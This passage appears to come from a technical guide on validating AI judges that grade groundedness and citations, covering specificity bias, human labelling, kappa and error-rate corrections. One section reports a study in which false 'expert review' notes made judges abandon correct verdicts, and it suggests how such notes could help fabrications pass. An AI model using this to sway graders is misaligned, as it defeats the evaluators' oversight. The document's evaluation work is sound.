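With search, GPT-5.2 produced far fewer bad references but attached unsupported content to good ones about as often as it did without search. In one of the paper's examples, an answer cites the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but that paper requires answers that don't change over time. A judge that only checked that the reference exists would pass this claim.

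HalluHard's judge counts partial support as no support, and the rules for legal claims forbid adding "specificity or certainty beyond the authority". One answer gave advice on teaching physics, including sample questions such as "What principle applies here?", and cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck. The judge found that the book supported the general advice but failed the claim because the book didn't contain the sample questions. The human verdict was that the claim had support. The judge would probably have passed a vaguer version of the advice.

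Extra detail also barely improved the scores. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited 1,073 distinct references at its high reasoning setting and 734 at its low one, but its hallucination rates were similar (44.8% and 46.2%, respectively).

Hedged answers do better here than under most rubrics, because the extractor skips statements of uncertainty and the judge doesn't count an admission of ignorance as a hallucination. But the hallucination rate, like FActScore, covers only the claims an answer makes, so an answer can score well by saying little. Fan and colleagues argue that they reduce this problem by sampling up to five claims from each response. Random sampling limits how much a long answer counts, but it doesn't change the expected failure rate within an answer.

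### From a working link to a supported claim

A judge can stop checking a citation too early. Suppose answer B linked to the real trial report instead of inventing Hallam and Reyes, but still gave the dropout rate as 22%. The link would open a page about the right trial, and the judge would find the error only by comparing the 22% with the report's figure.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured these stages separately in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. A program extracted each cited sentence and its link without a language model, fetched the page, and recorded whether the link worked. A model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts.

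| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links work, so a working link is almost no evidence that the page supports the claim. A judge that checked only whether the link worked and the page was relevant would pass about 94 of every 100 citations, and at least 46 of those 94 would fail a check for support.

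When the models did more research, their sources supported a smaller share of their claims. With a limit of two tool calls, GPT-5.4's sources supported 78.6% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% for both models throughout, so a judge checking only those would have missed the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping facts from many sources separate.

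The method may also exaggerate the failures. When a citation ends a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that lack one, including some the writer may not have meant it to cover. Longer reports could contain more such sentences, which might explain part of the decline. The relevance judge also received only the first 5,000 characters of each page.

The last column of the table measures citation support, although Onweller and colleagues describe it as factual accuracy. A true claim scores zero if the cited page doesn't contain it, and so does a claim the judge is unsure about. To calibrate the judge, they reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is a fairly light check for a test that produced thousands of decisions.

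### When a search finds nothing

If a judge searches for the Hallam and Reyes paper and finds nothing, the paper may not exist, or it may be behind a paywall, missing from the search index, or cited with a wrong detail. The two benchmarks treat such cases differently.

HalluHard's rules for legal sources count a citation as a hallucination if the judge finds no matching source, but not if a page needed for the check is blocked, times out or returns a "not found" error. A fabricated citation with an invented web address could therefore go uncounted, because such an address usually returns that error, while one with an invented case name and no link would be counted. The judge must search the web as well as open the link, which should catch some of the invented addresses.

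Onweller and colleagues do the reverse, giving zero to any link that fails to open, whether the model invented it or the publisher blocked the program. This catches fake addresses but also penalises real sources behind paywalls.

A judge can reject real sources even when it searches well. HalluHard's judge found the opinion in *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a 2003 court decision, but rejected the citation because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers, which a human checker did confirm. It also rejected a citation to a physics article because the pages were given as 637–644 instead of 637–645. The web-searching judge in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* was also too strict more often than too lenient. These errors affect answers that give exact references, since vague answers don't include page numbers for a judge to check.

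A judge could report "unable to check" as a separate result. If that result counted as a pass, answers that cite hard-to-find sources would score higher. Counting it as a failure would lower the scores of answers that rely on paywalled journals.

### Judges that check and then change their minds

A judge can find the evidence and still not follow it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that decided whether an AI agent had completed its task. The judges could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web to check. They assessed each case three times, and the majority verdict counted. The paper then repeated the test with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

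Across the five sets of tasks, the note led judges to reverse as many as 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correctly filled in, but still failed the agent, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of three other models classified the reversed verdicts. It found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The two smaller open models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon.

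In one set of tasks, the judge checked claims on the open web, which is similar to checking citations. In an example about films, the judge opened the same pages and saw the same facts with and without a false note. One source had a footnote but no clickable link, and another link led to the Simple English Wikipedia page for the correct film. The judge failed the answer only when it had read the note.

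The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated longer. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that telling a judge to investigate more won't help. But difficult cases probably take longer to investigate and are easier to overturn, so the extra investigation may not have caused the changes.

This study didn't test groundedness scores, and its note came from outside the answer. Real grading systems do pass on such notes, for example when a cheaper model screens the answers first. A false note that an answer's sources had passed an earlier check could therefore help a specific fabrication. Notes reporting success had less effect than notes reporting failure on four of the five sets of tasks, so false notes may be a greater danger to good answers. With a warning not to rely on earlier reviews, the note overturned 5% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts instead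 of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of the wrong ones instead of 30%.

### Where specificity bias can still enter

No study seems to have shown judges the same invented details under all three conditions, so comparing the conditions means comparing results from different tests. Judges that see only the answer are the most clearly vulnerable to specificity bias, although Kumar and colleagues found that such judges can also be too suspicious rather than too trusting.

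Search closes this gap only if the judge reads the source and compares it with the claim. A judge that only confirms that a source exists will catch the nonexistent Hallam and Reyes source but miss a false figure attributed to the real trial report. HalluHard's results suggest that systems that can search now make the second kind of error more often than the first. When the judge does read the source, many of its remaining mistakes penalize detail. It may mark a true claim as unsupported because it can't open a page or because the answer's wording is slightly more exact than the source's.

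The bias is least likely to affect a judge who has the complete documents, provided that the rubric also covers sources outside them. The trial report doesn't mention Hallam and Reyes, so a judge might treat their 22% as the result of a second real study. The Wells Fargo rubric prevents this by limiting the evidence to the cited background text. If the rubric's only criterion were whether an answer is well supported, the judge could count the invented study as support.

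## Validating a judge against human accuracy labels

A developer can't tell from a judge's prompt and evidence whether the judge will reward or punish detail. To find out, the developer needs people to check a sample of answers, and must then compare their verdicts with the judge's. The comparison is easy to misread. In one study, a citation judge agreed with 96% of a person's labels, but a judge that called every citation real would have agreed with 88%.

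### Building the labelled set

The sample should include answers from every system the judge will score. A small random sample may contain few fabrications, so it helps to add answers likely to contain them and then weight the results. If the sample includes one in 100 ordinary answers and one in 10 suspicious ones, each ordinary answer must count ten times as much as a suspicious one in any estimate of how the judge performs on normal traffic.

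Annotators label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. For the question about drug D, they would look up the patient numbers in the trial report. For answer B, they would also search for Hallam and Reyes (2019). If they only read the answer, they would have no more evidence than a judge that does the same.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), six language models first gave verdicts on 1,248 questions about citations. A human reviewer then confirmed the 870 unanimous verdicts and settled the other 378. A reviewer who starts from six matching verdicts could easily miss an error that all six models share, though the models may well have been right in those 870 cases.

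Each answer needs at least two annotators, because people make mistakes too. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) labelled 30 parts of chatbot answers in one round of blind checks and disagreed with the judge on 12. On a second look, he attributed five of those disagreements to his own errors.

Comparing two annotators' scores also helps show how clear the rubric is. In Farinas and colleagues' study of the university policy chatbot, three raters gave identical groundedness scores to 89.7% of the answers but identical correctness scores to only 55.8%. It would be unreasonable to expect a judge to match the human correctness scores almost perfectly when the raters often disagreed.

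Annotators need some knowledge of the field. Zain Naboulsi, who built the citation judge in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that an annotator who can't tell whether a legal citation refers to a real case would produce low agreement even if the labelling rules were perfectly clear.

When annotators disagree, they can go back to the source together or ask a third person to decide. The developer should keep the original labels, since agreement reached after discussion is weak evidence of how clear the task was. The judge then grades the same answers with the documents and tools it has in normal use. If its mistakes lead the developer to rewrite the rubric, the next check needs fresh answers, because the new rubric will fit the old ones too well.

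### Preference votes

Many companies already have people's votes on which of two answers they prefer, and these votes are cheaper to collect than accuracy labels. The votes are a poor standard for groundedness because voters rarely check sources.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers from two models that could search the web. For about 800 of the conversations, a language model read the cited pages and recorded whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of the votes, in which a larger coefficient means a feature is more strongly associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

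These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. The relevance labels also came from a model rather than a person. Still, a judge that only counted citations might agree quite well with these voters, and a developer who validated a groundedness judge against their votes could end up selecting for specificity bias.

### Labelling hedged answers

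An accuracy label marks an answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged guess gets the same label it would get without the hedge. People seem able to apply this rule, since in EMBER they judged answers with added expressions of doubt about as accurately as plain ones.

An admission of ignorance is not an attempt, but that label alone doesn't show whether the system was right to withhold an answer. Annotators also need to record whether the supplied documents contained the figure. The answers about drug D might get these labels:

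| Answer | Accuracy label | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| "About 14%, but I'm not sure" | Correct | Expresses doubt |
| B, specific fabrication | Incorrect | The cited study does not exist |
| C, admits ignorance | No attempt | Whether the system had the trial report |
| D, evasive | No attempt | Does not say what is missing |

Under Song and colleagues' rule, C should pass only if the system did not have the trial report.

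Mohammadi wrote more detailed rules for three-part questions where the supplied material covers only some of the parts. Under these rules, "I don't know" is the right response to an uncovered part. "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" is an unsupported claim, because the part about X still needs support despite the hedge. An added claim counts as unsupported even if it is true, and so does a stronger version of what the material says, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". Saying nothing about an uncovered part is as acceptable as saying "I don't know", so a developer who wants to separate C from D would need the extra label in the table.

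An automatic support score can't replace these labels. RAGAS, a widely used tool, measures the share of an answer's statements that the supplied documents support. Mohammadi tried it on 20 answers, and it scored all of them below the maximum, including five in which he had found nothing wrong. This is partly because it treats "I don't have that information" as a statement that the documents don't support.

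### Accuracy, kappa and the two error rates

Suppose annotators label 100 answers and a judge passes or fails each one. Suppose also that the hedged answers all correctly state that the documents lack the figure, so they should pass.

| Kind of answer | Number | Should pass? | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and true | 80 | Yes | 80 |
| Specific fabrication | 10 | No | 7 |
| Hedged | 10 | Yes | 5 |

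The judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the labels. It correctly judges 80 true answers, 3 fabrications and 5 hedges, so its accuracy is 88%. This is lower than the 90% a judge would score by passing every answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators pass 90% of the answers and the judge passes 92%. If each assigned verdicts at random at those rates, both would pass an answer 82.8% of the time and both would fail it 0.8% of the time, so chance agreement is 83.6%. Observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

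The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 85 of 90, or 94%. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 3 of 10, or 30%. The judge therefore wrongly fails 6% of good answers and wrongly passes 70% of bad ones.

Specificity bias doesn't show up even in these rates, so, as with mean scores, a developer has to report the errors separately for specific true answers, specific fabrications and hedged answers. The TPR looks excellent even though the judge fails half of the honest hedges, because most of the good answers are specific and true. The low TNR shows that the judge is lenient, but not whether detail makes it so. The bias is visible only in the separate rows of the table, where the judge passes 70% of fabrications and 50% of honest hedges.

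Each row also needs enough answers. If the judge passes 7 of 10 fabrications, its true pass rate for them could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

Kappa is hard to compare between studies because it depends on how common good answers are. A judge with a TPR and TNR of 90% has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the answers are good, but 0.43 if 95% are good.

### The judge that scored 96%

Naboulsi's citation checker first ran an automatic lookup, then passed any citations the lookup hadn't confirmed to the web-searching judge. He had decided in advance to use the checker at scale only if it agreed with at least 90% of blind human labels.

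The checker agreed with 96% of the labels on 50 citations, compared with 46% for the lookup alone. However, 44 of the 50 citations were real, so the checker matched only four more labels than it would have by calling every citation real. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

Naboulsi then labelled 150 citations from the main study, chosen so that many would be fabricated. He left the checker's evidence out of the labelling forms in case it influenced him. After weighting, the checker's accuracy was 71.9%, against 54.6% for calling everything real, a difference far too large to be chance. The checker caught 57 of the 73 fabrications (78.1%). The second sample was harder by design and came from different models, so the fall from 96% to 71.9% doesn't mean that the checker got worse. The lower score is better evidence that the checker works, because it beats calling everything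 real by a larger margin.

The labels also show where the mistakes were:

| What the checker did | Verdicts that matched the label |
|---|---|
| Lookup did not confirm the citation, judge called it real | 43 of 45 |
| Lookup did not confirm the citation, judge called it fabricated | 48 of 60 |
| Lookup called the citation real, judge never saw it | 12 of 20 |

Most of the judge's mistakes were false alarms about real citations. The lookup wrongly accepted eight of the 16 fabrications that the checker missed, so the judge had no chance to catch them.

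Naboulsi had trusted the lookup because only 4.3% of the citations it accepted in a pilot with a different model were doubtful. In the main study, 40% of the small sample were fabricated. He sent 6,852 accepted citations to the judge, which labeled 1,836 as fabricated. Among answers with citations, the share containing at least one fabrication rose from 50.6% to 56.3%. The lookup's errors were unevenly spread between the prompts he was comparing, and correcting them more than doubled one of his main effects. About a fifth of the judge's fabrication verdicts were wrong in the hand check, so the corrected results also contain errors.

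Naboulsi made all the labels himself. He worked blind, but he also wrote the labelling rules, and there was no second annotator to show how often another careful person would have disagreed.

### Drift and blocked pages

A validation describes how a judge behaved when it was tested. The behaviour of Naboulsi's judge changed as it processed 31,980 citations. He divided the run into three stretches based on how much checking the judge reported doing.

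| Part of the run | Citations | Judged with no reported checking | Called real | Called fabricated | Called unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Middle | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Late | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of citations stayed almost the same, so the judge or its tools must have changed. In the middle stretch, the judge more often gave a verdict without checking anything. Its rate of checking then recovered, but the rate of fabrication verdicts stayed high, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why.

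Naboulsi had the judge grade 500 of the earlier citations again, using exactly the same prompts. After weighting, about one verdict in six changed. Only nine of the 500 citations switched between "real" and "fabricated", and nearly all the other changes involved "unverifiable". The judge seems to have been fairly consistent except in what it concluded when it found no evidence. Most of Naboulsi's tests showed no sign that the drift affected some experimental conditions more than others, though they could have missed a small difference.

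A developer could detect this kind of drift sooner by recording the time of each verdict and having the judge grade the same few dozen labelled answers at intervals during the run.

The judge couldn't verify 188 of the 6,852 citations that Naboulsi returned. In 45 of those cases, it reported that a website had refused access, but the true number could be higher because it may not have reported every refusal. Medical citations were unverifiable more often than those from other academic fields (3.6% against 2.2%), probably because more medical journals are behind paywalls.

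The judge may instead have been too lenient with legal citations. It had no access to the case-law database used for the lookup, yet it called 57% of legal citations real, compared with 34% of academic and 27% of medical ones. It reached a verdict on nearly half of the legal citations after a single search. One search might confirm that a case with that name exists without confirming the volume and page number, so the judge may have passed some fabricated references. An overall accuracy figure would average any such leniency with the judge's strictness elsewhere.

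### Eight citation judges

Leung and colleagues' benchmark contains 624 citations from one long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping. The researchers altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date, adding an invented detail or linking to the wrong page. For each citation, eight judges decided whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. According to the labels, 79.3% of the pages were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim.

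The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that are right with the share of good citations it passes. The table also shows the result for a judge that passes everything, calculated from the shares of good citations.

| Judge | Relevance, F1 | Relevance, kappa | Support, F1 | Support, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
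| *Passes everything* | 0.885 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |

On relevance, only two of the eight judges have a higher F1 than a judge that passes every citation. F1 gives no credit for correctly failing a bad citation, so it overrates lenient judges when most citations are good. Kappa does give that credit, and every judge scores clearly higher on it than one that passes everything. On support, the differences between the judges are small enough to be noise.

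The judges were too strict here as well. They found between 42.9% and 72.0% of the pages relevant, compared with 79.3% in the labels. They also failed between 18.3% and 47.0% of the citations that did support their claims. Some of the strictness about relevance may come from the prompt, where the relevance question is whether the page provides "supporting information", which partly repeats the question about support.

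The judges rejected altered claims at rates from about 86% for the subtlest changes to nearly 100% for reversed statements. This result doesn't depend on the disputed labels, because the researchers knew which claims they had altered. It suggests that judges given the cited page seldom accept an invented detail. But the test used only one report, so it is hard to know how far the finding generalizes.

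### Agreement between judges

Judges can share mistakes, so agreement among several of them is not a safe substitute for human labels, even though human labels are expensive. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared rubric judges on seven sets of graded scores and found that they agreed with each other more than with the labels on every set. In Leung and colleagues' disputed cases, the six labelling models matched the human decision about support only 43% to 67% of the time.

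Goo and colleagues used five checkers, whose estimates of the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and examined three of them more closely. The three largely agreed on which citations were supported but agreed much less on which were not. Another checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that any one of them flagged. A high overall agreement rate would have hidden this disagreement, because most citations in the sample were good.

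The researchers also tested all five checkers on 208 scientific claims with human labels:

| Checker | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 |

DeBERTa-NLI, the strictest judge, failed three quarters of the supported claims. Goo and colleagues reasonably conclude that false alarms account for much of the high rate of unsupported citations it reported. But its error rates clearly don't carry over from one set of texts to the other, since it passed 25% of the supported claims in this test and at least 82% of all the citations in the systems' answers.

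Their remedy is to use human labels to set the threshold for flagging a citation. The checker scores each citation for how likely the passage is to support the claim. Suppose people have found 99 unsupported citations. The developer sorts the scores of these citations from lowest to highest and flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. On average, this rule catches at least 90% of unsupported citations, provided that the new ones resemble the labelled ones.

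That condition is hard to meet. The researchers set a threshold using mismatched passages from the same paper as the right one, and these mismatches were easy to reject. The threshold was meant to catch 90% of unsupported claims, but it caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported. A developer who validates a groundedness judge only on obvious inventions could be just as badly misled about how well it catches a wrong dropout rate attributed to the real trial report.

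### New rubrics and new systems

Mohammadi repeated his blind check each time he changed his rubric. Each check covered 30 parts of ten answers.

| Check | Judge | Matching labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| New verdict for added claims | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| Clearer rules, new answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
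| The same rules and answers | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

The original rubric had no verdict for an answer that was right but included an unsupported extra claim. Adding that verdict made the task harder for both the judge and the person. The difference between 0.52 and 0.61 amounts to two labels, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 is the better judge. The fall from 0.89 is much larger, and a developer who still quoted 0.89 after changing the rubric would have greatly overstated the judge's reliability.

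The missed cases matter for specificity bias because they are mostly good answers with a little extra certainty or detail. Across all the answers, Sonnet 5.5 found far more of these additions than Haiku 4.5 did. The choice of judge also affected how the systems compared. With no instruction to stay within the supplied material, Haiku 4.5 handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama 3.1 8B when Haiku 4.5 was also the judge. The gap disappeared when Sonnet 5.5 was the judge.

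Farinas and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's scores with the median score from their three human raters, measuring agreement with a kappa that counts small disagreements less than large ones. For groundedness, the judge's average was close to the human average (1.667 against 1.632), but kappa was only 0.40 because the judge scored some answers too high and others too low. For correctness, kappa was 0.14 and the judge scored higher on average (1.442 against 1.240). Pairs of human raters had average kappas of 0.87 for groundedness and 0.60 for correctness.

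The raters then scored answers from a second version of the chatbot, which ran the same model at full numerical precision. Kappa for groundedness hardly changed, at 0.39, but kappa for correctness rose to 0.46. Each test had about 40 answers, so the exact values are uncertain. The raters' average correctness score rose to 1.434, while the judge's scores rose much less. If the university had relied on the judge alone, it would have underestimated how much accuracy it was losing by running the cheaper version.

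### Correcting a pass rate

If the developer knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the share of answers that the judge passes. The judge passes good answers at the TPR and bad answers at 1 − TNR, so:

pass rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (pass rate + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

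Suppose a judge passes 70% of answers and has a TPR of 0.9. If its TNR is 0.6, the true rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. If its TNR is 0.4, the true rate is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 33%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the TNR, which is measured on the bad answers, and these are often the rarest in the labelled set.

The correction also makes the estimate less certain. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70% for the first estimate and 11% to 56% for the second, no matter how many unlabelled answers the judge has scored. They suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then concentrating on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

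### When errors depend on specificity

The formula assumes that the judge fails all incorrect answers at the same rate, but a judge with specificity bias fails hedges more often than fabrications. Suppose a developer wants to measure the share of correct answers from the two systems, which each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Neither a hedge nor a fabrication counts as correct here, so an ideal judge would fail both. The biased judge passes 90% of the correct answers and fails 80% of the hedges but only 40% of the fabrications.

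| | Hedging system | Fabricating system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Other answers passed | 8 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Pass rate | 62% | 78% |
| Estimate with one pooled correction | 44% | 76% |
| True rate | 60% | 60% |

A labelled set with equal numbers of hedges and fabrications would give a pooled TNR of 0.6. The correction then turns the two systems' average pass rate of 70% into the true 60%, but applying it to each system separately doubles the false gap between them from 16 points to 32. The formula subtracts the same amount from both pass rates and then divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.5 here, so it enlarges any gap between them, whether real or caused by the judge's bias.

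Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a TPR + TNR − 1 of 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. Sharing one correction between the models could give a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The study didn't look at specificity, but any difference in how a judge treats two systems has this effect. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system before sharing a correction.

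In the invented example, the developer could instead split the answers by how specific they are, which doesn't require knowing whether they are true. All 100 of the fabricating system's answers are specific, and for specific answers the TPR is 0.9 and the TNR is 0.4. The correction changes its 78% pass rate to 60%. The hedging system gives 60 specific answers, of which the judge passes 90%, so the formula estimates that all 60 are correct. Its other 40 answers are hedges that don't attempt the question and so can't be correct, which makes the hedging system's corrected rate 60% as well. Real answers won't separate so clearly into specific answers and hedges, and with a TNR of 0.4, precise estimates would need many labels.

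Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the error rates. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the sample:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose people pass 60% of 200 labelled answers and the judge passes 70% of them. If the judge passes 73% of 10,000 unlabelled answers, those answers are probably slightly better than the labelled sample, and with λ = 1 the estimate is 63%. The judge's leniency affects both of its pass rates, so it cancels in the difference between them. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ is near zero when the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with the labels.

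The labelled answers must represent the unlabelled ones, or the developer must weight them so that they do. Lee and colleagues point out that the method can be biased if the share of good answers differs between the two sets, whereas the correction formula still works as long as the TPR and TNR stay the same. Specificity bias is a reason to expect these rates to change when a system starts to hedge less or invent more. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference remained reliable when a judge's errors differed between two models, but it needed human labels for each model's answers.

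## Testing a rubric and changing what it rewards

Human labels can show that a judge passes too many fabrications, but they don't show whether detail is the reason. To find out, a developer can write versions of one answer that differ in only one property and compare their scores. The developer can later use the same versions to check whether a new rubric has fixed the problem.

### Matched answers about drug D

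The set should include true and fabricated answers, each in a specific and a general version. Otherwise a judge could look perfect just by giving detailed answers lower scores, as in JudgeBiasBench. For drug D, the developer might write these six answers, each eleven words long. The scores, from 1 to 5, are invented.

| Version | Answer | Judge without the trial report | Judge with the trial report |
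|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, true | "31 of the 220 patients in the trial left it early." | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| General, true | "Between 10% and 20% of patients in the trial left early." | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Specific, fabricated | "48 of the 220 patients in the trial left it early." | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| General, fabricated | "Between 20% and 30% of patients in the trial left early." | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Hedged guess, true | "Possibly 31 of the 220 patients left, but I'm not sure." | 3.9 | 4.5 |
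| Admits ignorance | "I don't know how many patients in the trial left early." | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Making a false answer vaguer can make it true. "Fewer than half of the patients" is a vaguer version of the fabricated figure, but it also fits the real figure, 14%. The two ranges avoid this problem because only one of them contains 14%.

The key measure is how much an exact figure adds to a fabricated answer:

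effect of unsupported detail = score of the specific fabrication − score of the general fabrication

For the judge without the report, this difference is 4.0 − 3.0, or 1.0 point. An exact figure also adds 1.0 to true answers, while truth adds only 0.5 on average. The judge is at fault for giving the extra point to either exact number, 31 or 48. The small effect of truth is not a fault in itself, because this judge can't know how many patients left. With the report, truth adds 3.1 points on average and unsupported detail adds nothing.

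The other two answers show how expressing doubt affects the score. Without the report, adding doubt to the true figure lowers the score by 0.6 points, and the specific fabrication scores 1.5 points higher than the admission of ignorance. This second gap put the fabricating system ahead in the earlier example of two systems.

A judge might prefer 31 to 48 for some reason unrelated to the trial. If the judge has the report, the developer can check this by changing the number of patients who left to 48 in a copy of the report. The true and fabricated answers should then swap scores if the judge is grading against the report.

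The developer needs separate versions of an answer to test the effect of citing a source, so that the effect of detail can be distinguished from that of authority. Each version could have one of three six-word endings: "according to the published trial report", "according to Hallam and Reyes (2019)" or, to appeal only to authority, "according to several leading heart specialists".

The developer should test many questions, because the effect of unsupported detail can vary between them. If the effect has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between questions, testing 100 questions estimates the average to within about 0.3 points. The developer should also score some answers twice to see how much scores change by chance.

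### Deciding in advance what may change the score

The developer should write down the expected effect of each edit before seeing any scores.

| Edit | Expected effect on a groundedness score |
|---|---|
| Replace a true figure with a fabricated one | Falls |
| Replace a fabricated range with a fabricated exact figure | Does not rise |
| Replace a true range with the true exact figure | No change, unless the rubric also rewards completeness |
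| Add doubt to a true figure | No change |
| Add an invented source | Does not rise |
| Replace a fabricated figure with "I don't know" | Rises |

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written law exams, includes a requirement that a grader's score must not go up because an answer cites invented sources, adds padding or contains hidden instructions. Nagl concludes that no rubric judge is yet robust to manipulation.

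A judge that gave every answer a 3 would pass all the "no change" tests, so the set also needs edits that should change the score. Chen and colleagues tested judges on both kinds in their study of exaggerated scientific claims. Invariance is the share of harmless edits, such as reordering a sentence, that leave the verdict unchanged. Sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits that change it. They chose each judge's cut-off to give an invariance of at least 0.90. The seven judges then averaged 0.945 for invariance but only 0.319 for sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093.

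Deleting a hedge changed the judges' verdicts only 21% of the time, the lowest rate for any change tested. The test measured overclaiming rather than groundedness, but it shows that a judge can seem stable because it fails to detect changes that matter.

People have to confirm which edits are harmless. Chen and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original. The annotators confirmed the intended direction of 246 of the 288 meaningful edits, but only 96 of the 190 supposedly harmless edits passed this check. Padding caused much of the failure, because the model that wrote the edits used phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. In an early batch of 46 padded sentences, 67.4% had a changed claim according to most annotators. Automatically rejecting such phrases reduced this to 10.9%.

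This matters when a developer adds words to make answers the same length. Setting a maximum length doesn't solve the problem either. RewardBench, a test for reward models, requires the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that, as a result, choosing the shorter answer was right in 59.7% of its pairs. Another test, RM-Bench, gives every pair three levels of style, and a program that used only surface features was right 54.7% of the time, closer to the 50% expected from guessing. This result supports combining every level of detail with both true and fabricated claims, as the drug D set does.

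### Catching errors for the right reason

A judge could catch every invented citation by distrusting all citations, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* includes controls for this kind of shortcut. Its judges had to spot answers that cited an outdated internet standard. For each of 48 standards that a newer one had replaced, the researchers wrote an answer citing the old document and a matching answer citing its successor. They also reused the first answer but dated the question before the replacement existed, which made the old citation correct. A fourth answer cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

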